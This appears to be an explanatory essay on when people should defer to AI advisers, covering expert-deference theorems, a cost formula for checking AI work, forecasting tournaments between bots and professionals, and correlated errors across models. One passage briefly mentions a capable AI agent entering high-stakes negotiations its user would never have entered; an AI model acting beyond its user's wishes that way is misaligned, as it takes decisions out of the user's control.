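Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and you must bet on rain or no rain, winning £1 if you are right and losing £1 if you are wrong. On your own, you expect to break even. A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance whenever it is going to rain, and a 20% chance whenever it isn't, will always pick the winning side, so you should let this forecaster bet for you. You should refuse one who always gives the true outcome only a 20% chance, because that forecaster would lose every bet.

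Dorst and colleagues prove that preferring the expert's decisions is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure. It is also equivalent to a condition they call total trust, under which, for example, if you learn that the expert expects at least 30 millimetres of rain, you should expect at least 30 millimetres too.

Copying the expert's probabilities exactly would be simpler, but it fails when experts doubt themselves. If you suppose that Bob is the expert, you should be certain that he is. But if Bob is only 80% sure, copying him would make you only 80% sure too. Total trust avoids this contradiction because it only requires your estimate to be at least as high as the expert's.

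Deference can also be limited to one subject. You might let a weather forecaster decide whether you take an umbrella but not whether you throw out last week's bananas. Even within that subject, you may do better by combining the expert's opinion with what you know. Suppose an underconfident forecaster says 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. You should prefer this forecaster's decisions to ones based on your own 50-50 guess. But the forecaster would turn down a ticket that costs 90p and pays £1 if it rains. If you hear "60%" and know that the forecaster says this only when it is going to rain, you should buy the ticket. So even when it is rational to let an expert decide for you, it can be better to hear the expert's opinion and decide yourself, as the total evidence view suggests.

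The theorem concerns what you expect of the expert, not how good the expert is. Ann may expect a chatbot's judgments on abortion to be more accurate than her own, and Beth may expect them to be less accurate. Both would be rational by this standard, and the theorem gives neither a reason to change her mind.

Dorst and colleagues also assume that the expert makes the decision using your goals. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and shows that letting an AI system make every possible decision for you requires its values to match yours almost perfectly. But for a limited kind of decision, greater accuracy can make up for different values. People already accept this trade-off with financial advisers, who charge fees their clients would rather not pay. If an adviser earns you 7% and takes 1%, you still do better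 than if you had earned 4% alone.

They add that a more capable agent may meet different problems, such as high-stakes automated negotiations that its user would never have entered. A good record on familiar problems doesn't show that the agent will handle these well. For AI safety, the result supports handing over particular tasks, such as running experiments, before handing over all strategic decisions.

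### A rule for checking

A simple calculation shows when checking pays. Suppose a serious error in your tax return would cost £1,000. You make one 10% of the time and an AI system makes one 4% of the time. Checking its work costs £20 of your time and catches 90% of its errors. If *e* is the system's error rate, *d* the share of errors the check catches, *L* the loss from an error and *k* the cost of the check, then

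$$\text{expected cost of checked deference} = k + e \times (1 - d) \times L$$

| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Your own judgment | 0.10 × 1,000 | £100 |
| Unchecked deference | 0.04 × 1,000 | £40 |
| Checked deference | 20 + 0.04 × 0.10 × 1,000 | £24 |

Checking is worthwhile when the average loss it prevents, *e* × *d* × *L*, is greater than its cost. Here it prevents an average loss of £36 and costs £20.

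If the check catches only 5% of errors, checked deference costs £58, more than deferring without checking. With these numbers, a check has to catch more than half of the errors to be worth paying for. Rereading a chatbot's advice about your marriage to see whether it sounds sensible may well not catch that many.

On these figures, deferring without checking still gives much better results than using your own judgment. Someone who knew that an adviser was wrong only 4% of the time should follow it even without checking its answers. But nobody could have discovered that error rate without checking answers at some point.

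A good check also makes the error rate matter much less. If the system's error rate could be anything from 1% to 30%, unchecked deference costs between £10 and £300, while checked deference costs between £21 and £50. The error rate matters least for machine-checked proofs. On moral questions, users have neither a known error rate nor a good check, so they can't use the formula to decide whether to defer.

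People may also disagree about how large the loss is. Suppose a council uses an AI system to screen applications for housing benefit, with the same error rate and check. One councillor thinks wrongly refusing a claim is as bad as losing £1,000, and another puts it at £200. The check is worth paying £20 for only if the loss is above about £556, so the first councillor should want it and the second should not, even though neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic.

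The rule simplifies by assuming that all errors cost the same, that the check never rejects a correct answer, and that fixing a caught error is free. If you have to use your own judgment whenever you catch an error, the £24 becomes £27.60. The rule also treats each decision separately, although programmers who handed their work to an AI assistant learned less about how to check such work later. Expected cost can also mislead when a loss is permanent. A 1% chance of losing £100,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of £1,000, but the larger loss could ruin someone who could easily afford the smaller one.

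### Building a track record

The 4% has to come from somewhere, and the best source is a track record. Suppose an AI system answers 60 independent questions and gets them all right. If its true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

or a little under 5%. So 60 correct answers in a row put the error rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. Even one mistake among the 60 raises that limit to about 8%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 answers without an error.

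This applies only to the kind of question in the test. The answers must also be independent, because sixty correct answers about one tax rule may show little more than that the system can apply that rule correctly.

Forecasts are a good way to build a track record. Epoch AI points out that the outcomes are not yet known when the models answer, so no model can have seen them in training. The forecasts can later be scored against what happened.

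Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments between AI systems (bots) and a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, the two sides answered 99 of the same questions, such as the average US petrol price in April. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. They chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that no bot was chosen for being lucky on the 99.

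Counting correct answers would be a poor way to score them. About 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the tournament turned out "No", so a program that always said "No" would have been right two-thirds of the time. Metaculus instead compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{bots' score} = 100 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}\right)$$

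If the bots give an event an 80% chance and the professionals give it 90%, the bots score −11.8 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the bots score +69.3, because they gave that outcome a 20% chance and the professionals gave it 10%.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average score was −20.03. It rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the true outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means 99.7%. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every individual bot.

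Results from other contests are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In August, de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition. De Neufville had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best forecasters, but now works with an AI forecasting company.

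The ForecastBench result is less secure than the Metaculus one because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and have not answered the questions given to newer systems. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that access to data helps on many questions, and that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but anyone can assess these objections without trusting it.

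A good record may also come from copying other people's forecasts. On some ForecastBench questions, the forecaster receives the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters and found none that demonstrably beat the price it had received. A program that just repeated the price would therefore have had an excellent record on these questions, but it would be no use on questions without a market.

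### From scored questions to unscored ones

People want forecasts mostly to help them make decisions, and decisions often depend on questions whose answers can never be checked against what happens. For example, a voter may want to know what a rent cap would do to housing supply. If the city adopts the cap, nobody will see how much builders would have built without it.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes research testing whether AI forecasting skill carries over to conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. For example, how likely is construction to fall if a city caps rents? Answers can be scored against events when the condition comes true. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and it is now preparing a new test.

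Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the voter's question. Cities may be more likely to cap rents when building is already slowing down, so building could fall after a cap even if the cap didn't cause the fall. To test causal forecasts, researchers at the institute use the computer strategy game *Freeciv*. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to compare the outcomes, which they can't do with real cities.

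A good record on scored questions supports trusting an AI on an unscored question if both need the same skill and if systems that do well on the scored questions have also done well on the testable questions most similar to the unscored one. Success in *Freeciv* would be some evidence that an AI can estimate the effects of a rent cap, though real cities are harder to predict. It would not be evidence that the AI can judge how much weight each effect deserves.

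Forecasts of AI progress show that skill on some questions may not carry over to others, even when the answers to both can eventually be checked. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, within the year. A single miss proves little, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This is a problem for developers who want AI advice on when to stop, since that advice depends on such forecasts.

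### When everyone asks the same adviser

If one adviser isn't reliable enough, it seems sensible to ask three and follow the majority. Suppose each is right with probability *p*, independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = p^2(3 - 2p)$$

If three advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Three copies of one adviser always agree, so their majority is right only 80% of the time.

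Real AI systems can be close to copies of one another, even when different companies make them. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared stock predictions from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. It was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone. Together, the three models provided as much information as 1.03 independent voters.

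Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how much the models shared mistaken ideas, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by that measure.

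The problem also appears on questions with an answer key. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A user who saw so many models agree on a wrong answer would naturally feel reassured.

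Asking models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both will accept 0.5% when their errors are independent, but 5% when the weaker model shares all of the better one's errors. In tests of 15 open models, pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated, but the share of false claims that both accepted hardly changed. It went from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Each model's accuracy affected this share more than its family did.

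Gorbett and colleagues also show how to catch some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But two models that consistently answer that 61 is larger will pass, so the test gives only the minimum number of shared errors.

Better models don't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, though they also make fewer. A user may therefore still be safer with two excellent models that make similar mistakes than with two mediocre ones that make different mistakes. For forecasting, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) reported the best results from combining models that were both accurate and different from each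 other. Adding more bots doesn't help by itself. In the summer Metaculus tournament, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Shared errors also create a risk that the decision rule misses, because the rule considers one user at a time. If 1,000 people each rely on a different adviser with an independent 4% error rate, about 40 of them will be wrong. If they all ask the same question of one system with that error rate, there is a 4% chance that all 1,000 will be wrong together. The expected number of errors is 40 either way, but in the first case the people who are wrong can compare their answers with those of the other 960, while in the second there is no different answer to compare. *Dangers of deference*, a 2022 forum post, similarly argues that widespread deference leads groups of people to make the same mistakes and leave worthwhile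 alternatives unexplored.

It can therefore be worth paying a few people to work without AI, even when each person would be right to defer to it. A tax office could have staff assess 1% of returns without AI, even if they make more mistakes than the AI system does. If the system misread a new rule on every return, the office would see the error when it compared those returns with the rest.
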